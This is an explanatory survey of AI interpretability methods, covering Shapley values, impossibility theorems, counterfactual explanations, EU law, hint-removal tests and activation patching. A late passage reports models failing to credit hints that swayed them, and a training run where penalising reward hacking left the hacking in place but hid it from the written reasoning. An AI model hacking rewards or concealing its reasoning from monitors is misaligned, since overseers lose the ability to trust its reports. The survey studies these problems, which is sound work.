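| Gradient | Keep their actual values | (1, 1) | No | Yes |
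| LIME | Come and go at random | From (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), depending on π | No | Depends on π and the penalty |
| Integrated Gradients | Move in step from the baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | Join in every possible order | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes, as properties of v |

For a given v, Shapley values are the only scores with all four properties. Integrated Gradients has a uniqueness result too. Any method that is complete, linear and gives null features 0, and that depends only on the function the network computes, must add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. The straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry. (Completeness has a gap here. The formula needs slopes along the whole path, and min(x1, x2) has none anywhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1).)

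These theorems narrow the choice of method less than it seems, because they assume the baseline and the value function v are already chosen. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores anyway. Most of the disagreement over Shapley values is about which v to use.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

A network with two inputs can't run on only one, so computing v for feature 1 alone requires a value for feature 2. The usual solution is to draw many values of feature 2 from a baseline set of inputs and average the outputs. These values can be drawn independently of feature 1 or conditional on its value.

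The weights (2,0) are one of the pairs that fit the two-weight model's training data perfectly. With these weights, the model outputs 2·x1, which does not depend on x2. The input is (1,1), and the baseline is half (0,0) and half (1,1), the two distinct inputs in the training set.

| Features kept | v with independent draws | v with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2 |
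| Feature 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Scores | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The columns differ only where feature 2 is kept. Independent draws, usually called interventional or marginal, take x1 from the whole baseline, so x1 is 0 half the time and the average output is 1. Conditional draws take x1 only from baseline inputs where x2 is 1. In those inputs x1 is also 1, so the output is 2. With conditional draws, feature 1 therefore scores ½·(2 − 1) + ½·(2 − 2) = 0.5, and feature 2 scores the same, although the model does not use it.

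This example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses weights (1,0) and explains that the null-feature axiom holds for v but not for the model. Keeping feature 2 changes v in the right-hand column because feature 2 carries information about feature 1, so the result only appears to breach the axiom.

Symmetry also needs careful interpretation, because features that a model treats alike can receive different scores. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the input is (2,2). If feature 1 is 2 in 90% of the baseline and feature 2 is 2 in half of it, their scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Some consider this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because the scores should explain why the output is above average, and the rarer value contributes more to that difference.

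### Who defends which draws

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, but their software used independent draws as an approximation. Others then tried to approximate the conditional draws more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this made the method worse, because independent draws were correct in the first place. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the algorithm's inputs. Age and income are related in the real world, but anyone can enter a different age without changing the income, and that is the intervention that matters for explaining what the algorithm did. It leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as independent draws assume.

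They also test both kinds of draw on linear models, where they take a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Independent draws come closer to this value. However, independent draws compute that same formula when the model is linear, so the result can't persuade anyone who rejects the formula as the definition of a contribution.

Some researchers prefer conditional draws because independent draws create impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. A network has had no training on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Aas and colleagues argue that this can make explanations wrong when features are highly correlated. Frye and colleagues want explanations to stay within the range of real data.

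In the two-weight model, the weights (2,0), (1,1) and (5,−3) give the same output on every input in the baseline. Conditional draws give all three models the scores (0.5, 0.5). Independent draws give (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −1.5), because they also run the models on (1,0) and (0,1), where the outputs differ. Someone who wants to know what a particular model computes needs the scores from independent draws, but the differences may not matter to someone who only ever sees inputs like those in the baseline.

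Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, defend a third option. They want the explanation to include how the features affect each other in the world, so they use

> v(S) = average of f(X) after do(the features in S take their actual values)

where do(…) means an intervention in the world. The missing features then respond to the change as they really would. For the model that reads only feature 1, the scores now depend on why the features agree. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 makes feature 1 equal to 1 too, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If feature 1 causes feature 2, or something else causes both, setting feature 2 does nothing to feature 1, and the scores are (1, 0). Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct effect and an indirect one that works through other features. Feature 2's score of 0.5 is entirely indirect.

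For example, suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. With independent draws, the explanation for a 13 °C day is the same in autumn and in winter, although people would normally mention that 13 °C is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Independent draws also give no credit to root causes that act only through other features, such as a genetic marker.

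An earlier proposal by Frye and colleagues averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If feature 2 is the cause, the scores are (0, 1). Heskes and colleagues object that these scores can change when someone adds a causal link of zero strength. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true, and it has just output 1, each feature scores 0.25 when there is no causal link. Adding a zero-strength link from feature 1 to feature 2 changes the scores to (0, 0.5).

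Rozenfeld uses such ordered scores against conditional draws. In the example above they are (1, 0) if feature 1 comes first and (0, 1) if feature 2 does, and the conditional scores are the average of the two. Conditional draws therefore amount to assuming that each feature causes the other, just because they are correlated. Rozenfeld concludes that they are unsound, while impossible inputs are a practical problem that one can often reduce. Others think that the choice depends on the purpose. Rozenfeld cites a paper by Chen and colleagues that recommends independent draws for staying "true to the model" and conditional ones for staying "true to the data". *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also treats the options as suited to different jobs. (It uses "interventional" for draws from a causal model of the world, which Janzing and colleagues do not.)

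Janzing and colleagues seem right when the question is how the input led to the output. In the equation output = f(weights, input), changing x2 while x1 stays the same has no effect when the weights are (2,0). But a loan applicant who asks how a better job would affect her application is asking about the world, where a new job also changes her income. Answering her requires a causal model of the features, which data about correlations alone cannot provide.

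### The impossibility theorems

People often read a score as a forecast. If income has a positive score, a higher income should help, and if it scores zero, income shouldn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for any method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent draws. (They expect similar results for conditional draws but leave the proof to future work.)

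A score that satisfies completeness can be zero even when the model's output depends on the feature. Let f(x) = x − x², with the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. Because x is the only feature, completeness alone determines its score, which is f(1) − f(0) = 0 − 0 = 0. Yet the slope at x = 1 is 1 − 2 = −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output by about the same amount. The score would also be 0 for a model that always outputs 0, where x has no effect.

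To make this general, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. There are two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that its output rises with feature j (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). The user sees only the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability that depends on them. The specificity of the test is its chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, for whichever rising model makes that chance lowest. Its sensitivity is its chance of correctly rejecting it, for whichever falling model makes that chance lowest. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and always rejecting achieves 0 and 1. The main theorem is that

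> specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so that no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The same holds for testing whether the output responds to the feature at all. The theorem assumes that feature j can vary continuously within some range around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values somewhat outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough. Whatever the two hypothesised behaviours are, there must be models that behave in that way within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, and linear models don't.

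The proof builds two models that get the same score but behave differently near the input. Let the input be 1, the range 0.75 to 1.25, and the baseline 0. Within the range, one model outputs x and the other 2 − x, so one rises and the other falls, and both output 1 at the input. Below 0.75, let each follow a straight line that reaches 1 at x = 0. By completeness, both score f(1) − f(0) = 0. A test that uses only this score must reject with the same probability t in both cases, so its specificity is at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t. Ending the lines at another height would give both models a different score, so every score is compatible with every behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when one-feature functions are added together, each feature keeps the score it would have had alone.

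This result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. One of Bilodeau and colleagues' two replies is a calculation for the simple models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline has mean 0 and its average xⁿ lies between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models.

The other is a set of experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, such as credit applications and measurements of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks with different seeds and scored the features of 20 test examples. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more and, as a separate task, whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they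 moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and reran the network.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which makes sense because both tasks concern small changes. No method did much better than chance on the images, but that test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely makes much difference to an image classifier. The tabular results are stronger evidence and closer to how people use these scores in lending or medicine.

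The scores are still correct. For x − x², a score of 0 reflects that the output is the same at 1 as at 0. But it would be a mistake to conclude that x has no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. This works if there is a limit L to how fast the output can change, because an effect of size ε must then extend over a width of at least ε/L. With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, that width is a fifth of the range, and eleven random tries find the effect more than 90% of the time.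 The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 runs. Methods that search for a change that would alter the output do this more efficiently.

### Later work on the limits of scores

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) avoids the theorems by giving up their axioms, completeness and linearity. It scores a language model's internal representations and weights instead of its inputs. The method learns scores that determine which k parts of the model keep their values from one run while the rest take theirs from another. This choice depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes their sum but not the choice. The method therefore isn't complete, and a separate argument shows that it isn't linear. Avoiding the theorems doesn't prove that the method works, and gradients, which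 aren't complete either, still did badly on the images.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related theorem, checked by computer, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. This is because equally good models may rely on different features. In the two-weight case, the weights (2,0) and (0,2) fit the training data equally well but rank the features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking must change depending on which model training produces. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models, which here would give a tie. The tie describes the training recipe but not either model, since each uses only one feature.

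### Language models and interactions between words

Scores for single words can miss what a sentence means. *SPEX* (2025) masks words in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to see how a language model's output changes. Suppose that the model rates the full sentence +1 for positive, −1 when only one of "never" and "fails" is masked, and +1 when both are masked. Each word then has a Shapley value of ½·(−2) + ½·(+2) = 0, even though masking it alone reverses the rating. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry also gives each word 0, because the two scores must be equal and add up to 0.

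The remedy is to score combinations of words as well. *SPEX* writes the output as a sum with one term for every possible set of words:

> f(masking) = sum over sets K of F(K) · (−1)^(number of words in K that are masked)

In the example, the set {"never", "fails"} has F = 1 and every other set has F = 0, so a single interaction describes all four ratings exactly.

A sentence of n words has 2ⁿ sets of words, so computing every term is infeasible for a long text. But an algorithm can find the few large terms from far fewer runs if nearly all the others are close to zero, as the experiments in *SPEX* indicate. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a paper on reducing the number of runs further, SPEX was the first robust method for interactions to reach about 1,000 input features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes such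 interactions, also finds very few large ones in language models. It cites a related algorithm that takes roughly n·K·log n steps, where K is the number of interactions that matter. For 1,000 words and 100 interactions, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets. Treating phrases or whole sentences as the units also makes n smaller.

Interactions account for credit that belongs to several words together, but they leave open what should replace a missing word. Masking is one choice of baseline, and masked sentences are unusual inputs for a language model. The interactions describe how the output changes when words are masked, and it could change quite differently when the sentence is reworded.

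## Finding which changes to an input would change the output

The impossibility theorems mean that a refused loan applicant can't safely infer from a feature's score what would happen if that feature changed. She can learn more from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to her application that would have led the model to approve it, for example "if your income had been €40,000, the bank would have granted the loan".

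### The nearest input with a different output

Most refused applicants would have got the loan as millionaires, which is true but no help. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, therefore look for the input x′ that gets the desired output and is nearest to the actual input x. They minimise

> λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the output to reach, and λ sets how heavily a miss counts. The distance d is

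> d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xk − x′k| / MADk

MADk, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. Dividing a change in feature k by MADk measures the change relative to how much people usually differ on that feature.

Suppose that a bank computes

> score = income + 2·savings − debt

with all amounts in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 36. Nora has an income of 30, savings of 4 and a debt of 12. Her score is 30 + 8 − 12 = 26, ten points short. Let the median absolute deviation be 10 for income, 5 for savings and 10 for debt.

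| Change to Nora's application | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 40 | 36 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Savings from 4 to 9 | 36 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Debt from 12 to 2 | 36 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Income from 30 to 35 and savings from 4 to 6.5 | 36 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

No counterfactual is nearer than these four, because each unit of distance adds ten points, whichever feature is changed. Infinitely many other combinations of changes are equally near. A program that reports only one has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by the order of the columns in its database, and Nora might mistake the one it reports for the reason behind the refusal.

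The tie also depends on which reference group is used to calculate the deviations. If incomes in that group varied twice as much, the change in income would have a distance of 0.5 and would be the single nearest counterfactual. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats this as a key difficulty, since the scales of different features rarely correspond in any meaningful way.

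One can search for x′ by gradient descent, as in training, but changing the input instead of the weights. If only Nora's income changes, by an amount t, the search minimises λ·(10 − t)² + t/10, which is smallest at t = 10 − 1/(20λ). With λ = 0.1, the search stops at an income of 39.5, and Nora is still refused. With λ = 1, it stops at 39.95. So λ has to be increased until the shortfall is negligible.

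In a neural network, gradient descent can also return a distant counterfactual when a nearer one exists, or find none at all. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) avoids both failures with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous and whole-number variables together. Many networks consist of units that output either their own input or 0, whichever is larger. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records which it outputs, and for any one setting of these variables the network is linear and the search is easy. Thirty units have over a billion settings, but a solver can discard large groups of them at once by showing that they contain nothing nearer than the nearest counterfactual found so far. The method guarantees the nearest counterfactual for every individual, and its reported running times are comparable to those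 of gradient methods.

The nearest input that changes the output may be unrealistic. For a photograph, it usually differs from the original only by noise too faint to see. Security researchers call such an input an adversarial example. It solves the optimisation problem but explains very little to a person. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into short codes and expands them again, to find several counterfactuals that are likely to occur in real data. This method does not require a measure of distance between inputs, but the autoencoder influences which counterfactuals it finds.

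### The smallest part of an input that is enough

Instead of asking which changes would alter the output, one can ask which features already guarantee it. Call a set S of features sufficient if

> f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S

A sufficient reason, in the terminology of researchers who analyse models with logic, is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

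Ruth applies to the same bank with an income of 10, savings of 2 and a debt of 20. The bank's form accepts incomes up to 60, and savings and debts up to 20. Her income and savings together guarantee a refusal, because even with no debt she would score only 10 + 4 = 14. Her income and debt also guarantee it, because even with the highest savings the form accepts she would score only 10 + 40 − 20 = 30. No single feature guarantees a refusal. The refusal therefore has two sufficient reasons, {income, savings} and {income, debt}.

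In Ruth's counterfactuals, she gets the loan by changing either her income alone or her savings and debt together. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each group of features whose change could reverse the decision, because otherwise changing features outside the reason could reverse it. Both of Ruth's reasons therefore include her income. Changing any one of Nora's three features could reverse the decision in her case, so her only sufficient reason is all three together.

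A simple procedure finds one sufficient reason. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping a feature only if the remaining ones would not be enough on their own. For Ruth, it keeps income, drops savings, and then has to keep debt, which leaves {income, debt}. If it tries debt before savings, it ends with {income, savings}.

With n features, the procedure needs only n checks. For a linear model, each check is one calculation with the free features at their most favourable values. For a neural network, each check requires proving that no setting of the free features changes the output, and no known method does this quickly for every network. Finding the smallest of all sufficient reasons is harder. Whether a reason is sufficient also depends on the range of permitted inputs. If the form accepted savings of up to 30, Ruth's income and debt would no longer guarantee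 a refusal.

For a photograph, a guarantee over all possible values of the other pixels would usually require keeping almost the whole picture. The method for image classifiers that comes out of Chockler and Halpern's work on actual causes asks for less, namely that the chosen pixels produce the label when the others are grey, say. It ranks parts of the image by their responsibility:

> responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

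where k is the smallest number of other parts that one has to grey out, without changing the label, before greying this part changes it. Suppose that a classifier outputs "cat" whenever it gets the face and at least one ear. Greying the face changes the label at once, so k = 0 and the face has a responsibility of 1. Greying the left ear matters only once the right ear is grey, so each ear has a responsibility of ½. The background has 0.

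Adding the parts back in order of responsibility restores the label once the face and one ear are visible, so those two parts are the explanation. Testing every combination of individual pixels would be impossible, but four patches have only 16 combinations. ReX, a program that Chockler developed with other researchers, therefore splits the image into a few patches, computes their responsibilities, and splits only the important patches further. It repeats this with different random splits because a split can cut through the face. The result is approximate, and it doesn't show what the classifier would output if something other than grey surrounded the face and ear.

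### Changing the application and changing the applicant

Nora learns that a debt of 2 instead of 12 would have got her the loan, so she puts all her savings of 4 towards the debt. Her debt falls to 8, but her score also falls, from 26 to 22. The counterfactual was correct about the model, but it held her savings fixed, and she couldn't reduce her debt without spending them.

Algorithmic recourse is the search for actions that would get a person a better decision. It replaces the distance between two applications with the cost of an action, and works out the action's other effects before running the model:

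> minimise cost(action), provided that f(features after do(action)) is an approval

Here do(…) is an intervention in the world, as it was for causal Shapley values, so the calculation needs a structural causal model of the applicant. Suppose that Nora's savings follow the equation

> savings = 0.1·income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects them. Her actual figures give u = 4 − 3 = 1. If her income rises by 8.34, her savings rise by 0.834, and her score goes up by 8.34 + 2·0.834, or just over ten points. She therefore needs a smaller rise than the 10 in the table.

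This advice is reliable only if the equation correctly describes how income affects savings. Income and savings would also be correlated if careful people both saved more and got better jobs, and in that case Nora's savings might not change when her income rose. Even with the right equation, the advice can fail if the bank retrains its model before she applies again.

### Whether counterfactuals give the causes

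Recourse concerns future decisions, but Nora may also want to know why the bank refused her. According to Woodward, a variable is a direct cause of an outcome, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on it changes the outcome while the others stay fixed. Changing Nora's income to 40 while keeping her savings and debt fixed changes the decision, so her income is a direct cause of it.

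The same test works for counterfactuals that change several features. If changing income and savings together reverses a decision, one can treat the pair as a single variable, and that variable passes the test. Every correct counterfactual explanation therefore identifies at least one cause. This guarantee is rather weak by itself, because changing income and shoe size together could also pass, even if shoe size has no effect on the decision. But the nearest counterfactual never includes an unnecessary change, since removing it would give a nearer one.

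A list of nearest counterfactuals can still omit causes. Suppose the bank also adds ten points for applicants from certain districts, and Nora lives in another. Her address is a cause of the refusal, because a different one would have reversed it. But if the bank sets the distance for a change of address at 3, the search returns only income, savings and debt. A bank could choose its distances deliberately to hide a cause. It could also omit causes without meaning to hide anything, by restricting the search to changes that applicants can make. This excludes age and ethnicity, the features most likely to make a decision unlawful.

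One remedy is to produce two lists, one of every change, however large, that could have reversed the decision, and one of practical changes. The complete list would take a lot of computation, because twenty features form over a million groups and each group has many combinations of values to try. It would also be too long to read, although an applicant could search it for the features that worried her.

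Another objection is that features such as income and savings depend on each other, so changing one alone is unrealistic. One reply is to combine dependent features into a single variable. This seems unnecessary for explaining what the model did, since one can change its inputs separately, but it matters for recourse. There is also psychological evidence that people would often rather hear about a typical successful applicant than about the smallest change that would alter the decision, so a causally complete list of changes might not be what they find most useful.

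### What EU law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but resisted telling her more, citing trade secrecy.

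The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. Its main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

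The Court said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court thus permitted counterfactual explanations without ruling that they always satisfy the law, and it left the decision in her case to the Austrian court. The wording also seems to require more than a single nearest counterfactual. If Nora heard only that a higher income would have got her the loan, she would not know that the bank had used her address. A bank that wants to rely on the judgment would be safer reporting how the result varies with each piece of data it used.

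### Removing a hint or a passage from a prompt

Rerunning a model on changed inputs also works for text, but there are many more possible changes to choose from. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, used an autoencoder to generate natural variations of a sentence instead of masking words. They ran the model on each variation and, for every word of the original output, fitted a formula that used the input words present to predict whether that output word would appear. To check the method, they applied it to a pronunciation dictionary, where they could label by hand which letters produce which sounds. The method's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised system trained on the whole dictionary.

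With current language models, people more often want to know about a larger piece of the prompt, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or the result of a search tool. The effect of a hint that points to answer B is

> effect = probability of B with the hint − probability of B without it

Because the answers are random samples, one has to estimate both probabilities from repeated runs. If the model answers B in nine of ten runs with the hint and in two of ten without it, the estimated effect is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.16. With a hundred runs of each kind and the same proportions of B answers, the standard error would be about 0.05.

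Replacing the hint with one for C isolates the effect of which answer the hint favours, whereas removing it also includes any effect of having a hint at all. Overdetermination is a problem here too. If two retrieved passages both state the answer, removing either one may change nothing, so one should also remove both together.

### Models' own accounts of what influenced them

A user who wants to know whether a hint mattered would find it much easier to ask the model. The removal test makes it possible to check the reply. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, a study from October 2026, ask whether a model credits a piece of information when, and only when, its answer depended on it. They take the model's answer with the information present and then run the model four times without it:

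- The information is influential if the answer matches the one it points to, and at most one of the four reruns gives that answer.
- It is non-influential if the answer doesn't match, or if at least three of the four reruns give the same answer anyway.
- If exactly two reruns do, the case is left out.

A label based on four reruns is noisy. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with the hint and would give it half the time without the hint. The rule then labels the hint influential with probability 5/16, labels it non-influential with probability 5/16, and otherwise drops the case. "Non-influential" also means only that the answer didn't change, and the hint may still have made the model more likely to give that answer.

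Zhou and colleagues measure the accuracy of the model's statements by

> balanced accuracy = ½·(share of influential cases that it credits + share of non-influential cases that it doesn't)

A model that always or never credits the information scores 0.5. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on questions about trivia and common misconceptions where a user suggested an answer. Nine credited the suggestion in 1–31% of cases when it influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of cases when it influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases when it made no difference.

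Their training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to correct the model's responses. The model reasons through a question, answers it, and ends with a line that names what it relied on. The researchers rewrite only that line to agree with the test, then fine-tune the model on the result. The balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, accuracy was 0.50, so learning the format doesn't explain the gain.

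These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any model, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Cases where the two agree are harder, since the rule can only guess there. On these cases, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, a smaller gain but better evidence that it learned something about how answers depend on suggestions.

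The training carried over to some kinds of information it hadn't included. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for claims of expertise, but barely changed for notes in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting search tools and similar sources, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either a suggestion or nothing. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "relied on: none" as proof, and recommend rerunning the model when the stakes are high.

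Accurate statements also don't show that a model has special access to its own workings, because it might just have learned which hints tend to sway models like it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) test for such access by training models to explain both themselves and each other. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model got both parts right.

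| Model making the prediction | About Qwen | About Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 62.7 | 33.1 |
| Llama, after training | 14.6 | 18.2 |

Before training, Qwen got 30.2% of its predictions about itself right and predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases. Training clearly helped Qwen, but the evidence for special access is mixed. Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did, which is evidence against special access. But Li and colleagues point out that each model was better at predicting itself than at predicting the other. This can't be just because Qwen is easier to predict, since Llama found Qwen harder to predict than itself. However, Llama predicted itself less than four points better than it predicted Qwen, and after training Llama was no better than chance at naming the new answer.

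A model sometimes mentions a hint in its written reasoning but not in its final answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge in its reasoning any suggestions that influenced it. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer, the only part that users saw.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't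 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The fall in mentions could have been a side effect of training in general, so Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although Google compared only two runs.

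## Following the computation inside the model

Rerunning a model without a hint shows whether the hint affected the answer, but not how the network got from the hint to the answer. The model's written reasoning may not show this either. However, anyone with the weights can record every number the forward pass computes, and can change any of them to see what effect that has.

### The network as a causal model

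A forward pass is already a structural causal model. Its variables are the network's internal values, called activations, and each layer's equations compute its activations from earlier ones. Take a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units that both copy it:

> a = x
>
> b = x
>
> output = min(1, a + b)

In a language model, the researcher has to choose the variables. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons each, process each token's list separately. Heads, blocks, single neurons and weighted combinations of neurons can all serve as variables.

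### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component by overwriting its activation with an uninformative value, often 0. In the small network at x = 1, units a and b are both 1 and the output is min(1, 2) = 1. Setting a to 0 gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and setting b to 0 gives the same. Setting both to 0 gives 0. The output is overdetermined by units inside the network, so someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

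Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with activations from another. A clean run produces the output to explain, a corrupted run uses an altered input that produces a different output, and a third run combines activations from both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which clean activations are necessary for the output, while denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which are sufficient to restore it.

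With x = 1 as the clean run and x = 0 as the corrupted one, the results depend on how the network combines its units:

| Output rule | Clean output | Corrupted output | Noising a | Denoising a | Unit a is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | sufficient, not necessary |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | necessary, not sufficient |

"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything the two runs share. If both prompts are in English, for example, patching can't reveal the components the model needs to read English.

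### What the replacement value assumes

Suppose that x is 0 in half of all inputs, and that we ablate both units at x = 1:

- With zeros, the output is 0.
- With each unit's average, 0.5, the output is min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the ablation seems to have no effect.
- With both values from one randomly chosen run, the output is 0 or 1, and averages 0.5.
- With a separate random run for each unit, both are 0 only a quarter of the time, and the output averages 0.75.

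Zero ablation treats 0 as "no signal". Mean ablation treats the average as neutral, although neither unit ever takes its average value of 0.5. Resampling uses only values that occur, but drawing them separately can combine values that never occur together, as with independent draws for missing input features. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that these choices can change a study's conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some replacements put a model into states it wouldn't normally enter. It recommends corrupting the prompt by swapping in similar tokens.

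In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to 0 reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong options by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to 0 did almost nothing. Giving the chosen neurons their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those values hardly differ from question to question. Setting them to 0 had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that the neurons held information about a particular capital, such as Paris. The comparison with random neurons, which is the usual control, couldn't have revealed this.

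### Direct and indirect effects

Changing x from 0 to 1 can affect the output through a and by other routes. Mediation analysis measures each part by letting a respond while the rest stays put, or the reverse:

> indirect effect through a = f(x = 0, with a as it is at x = 1) − f(x = 0)
>
> direct effect = f(x = 1, with a as it is at x = 0) − f(x = 0)

The direct effect is the effect through any route that avoids a, which in this network is the route through b. If the output were 2a + b, the indirect effect would be 2 and the direct effect 1, which add up to the total of 3. With min(1, a + b), the indirect, direct and total effects are all 1, so each path appears to carry the whole effect. If we instead start from the run at x = 1 and remove one path, the output doesn't change, so each path appears to carry nothing. A statement such as "60% of the effect goes through this attention head" is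 therefore incomplete without the run the calculation started from.

In a transformer, an attention head's output reaches many later components. Path patching can change the value that one of them receives while the others still receive the original. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as an extension of activation patching to the connections between components.

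### Circuits

Researchers combine these results into a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on some task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, score a circuit by

> necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / (full performance)
>
> sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (full performance)

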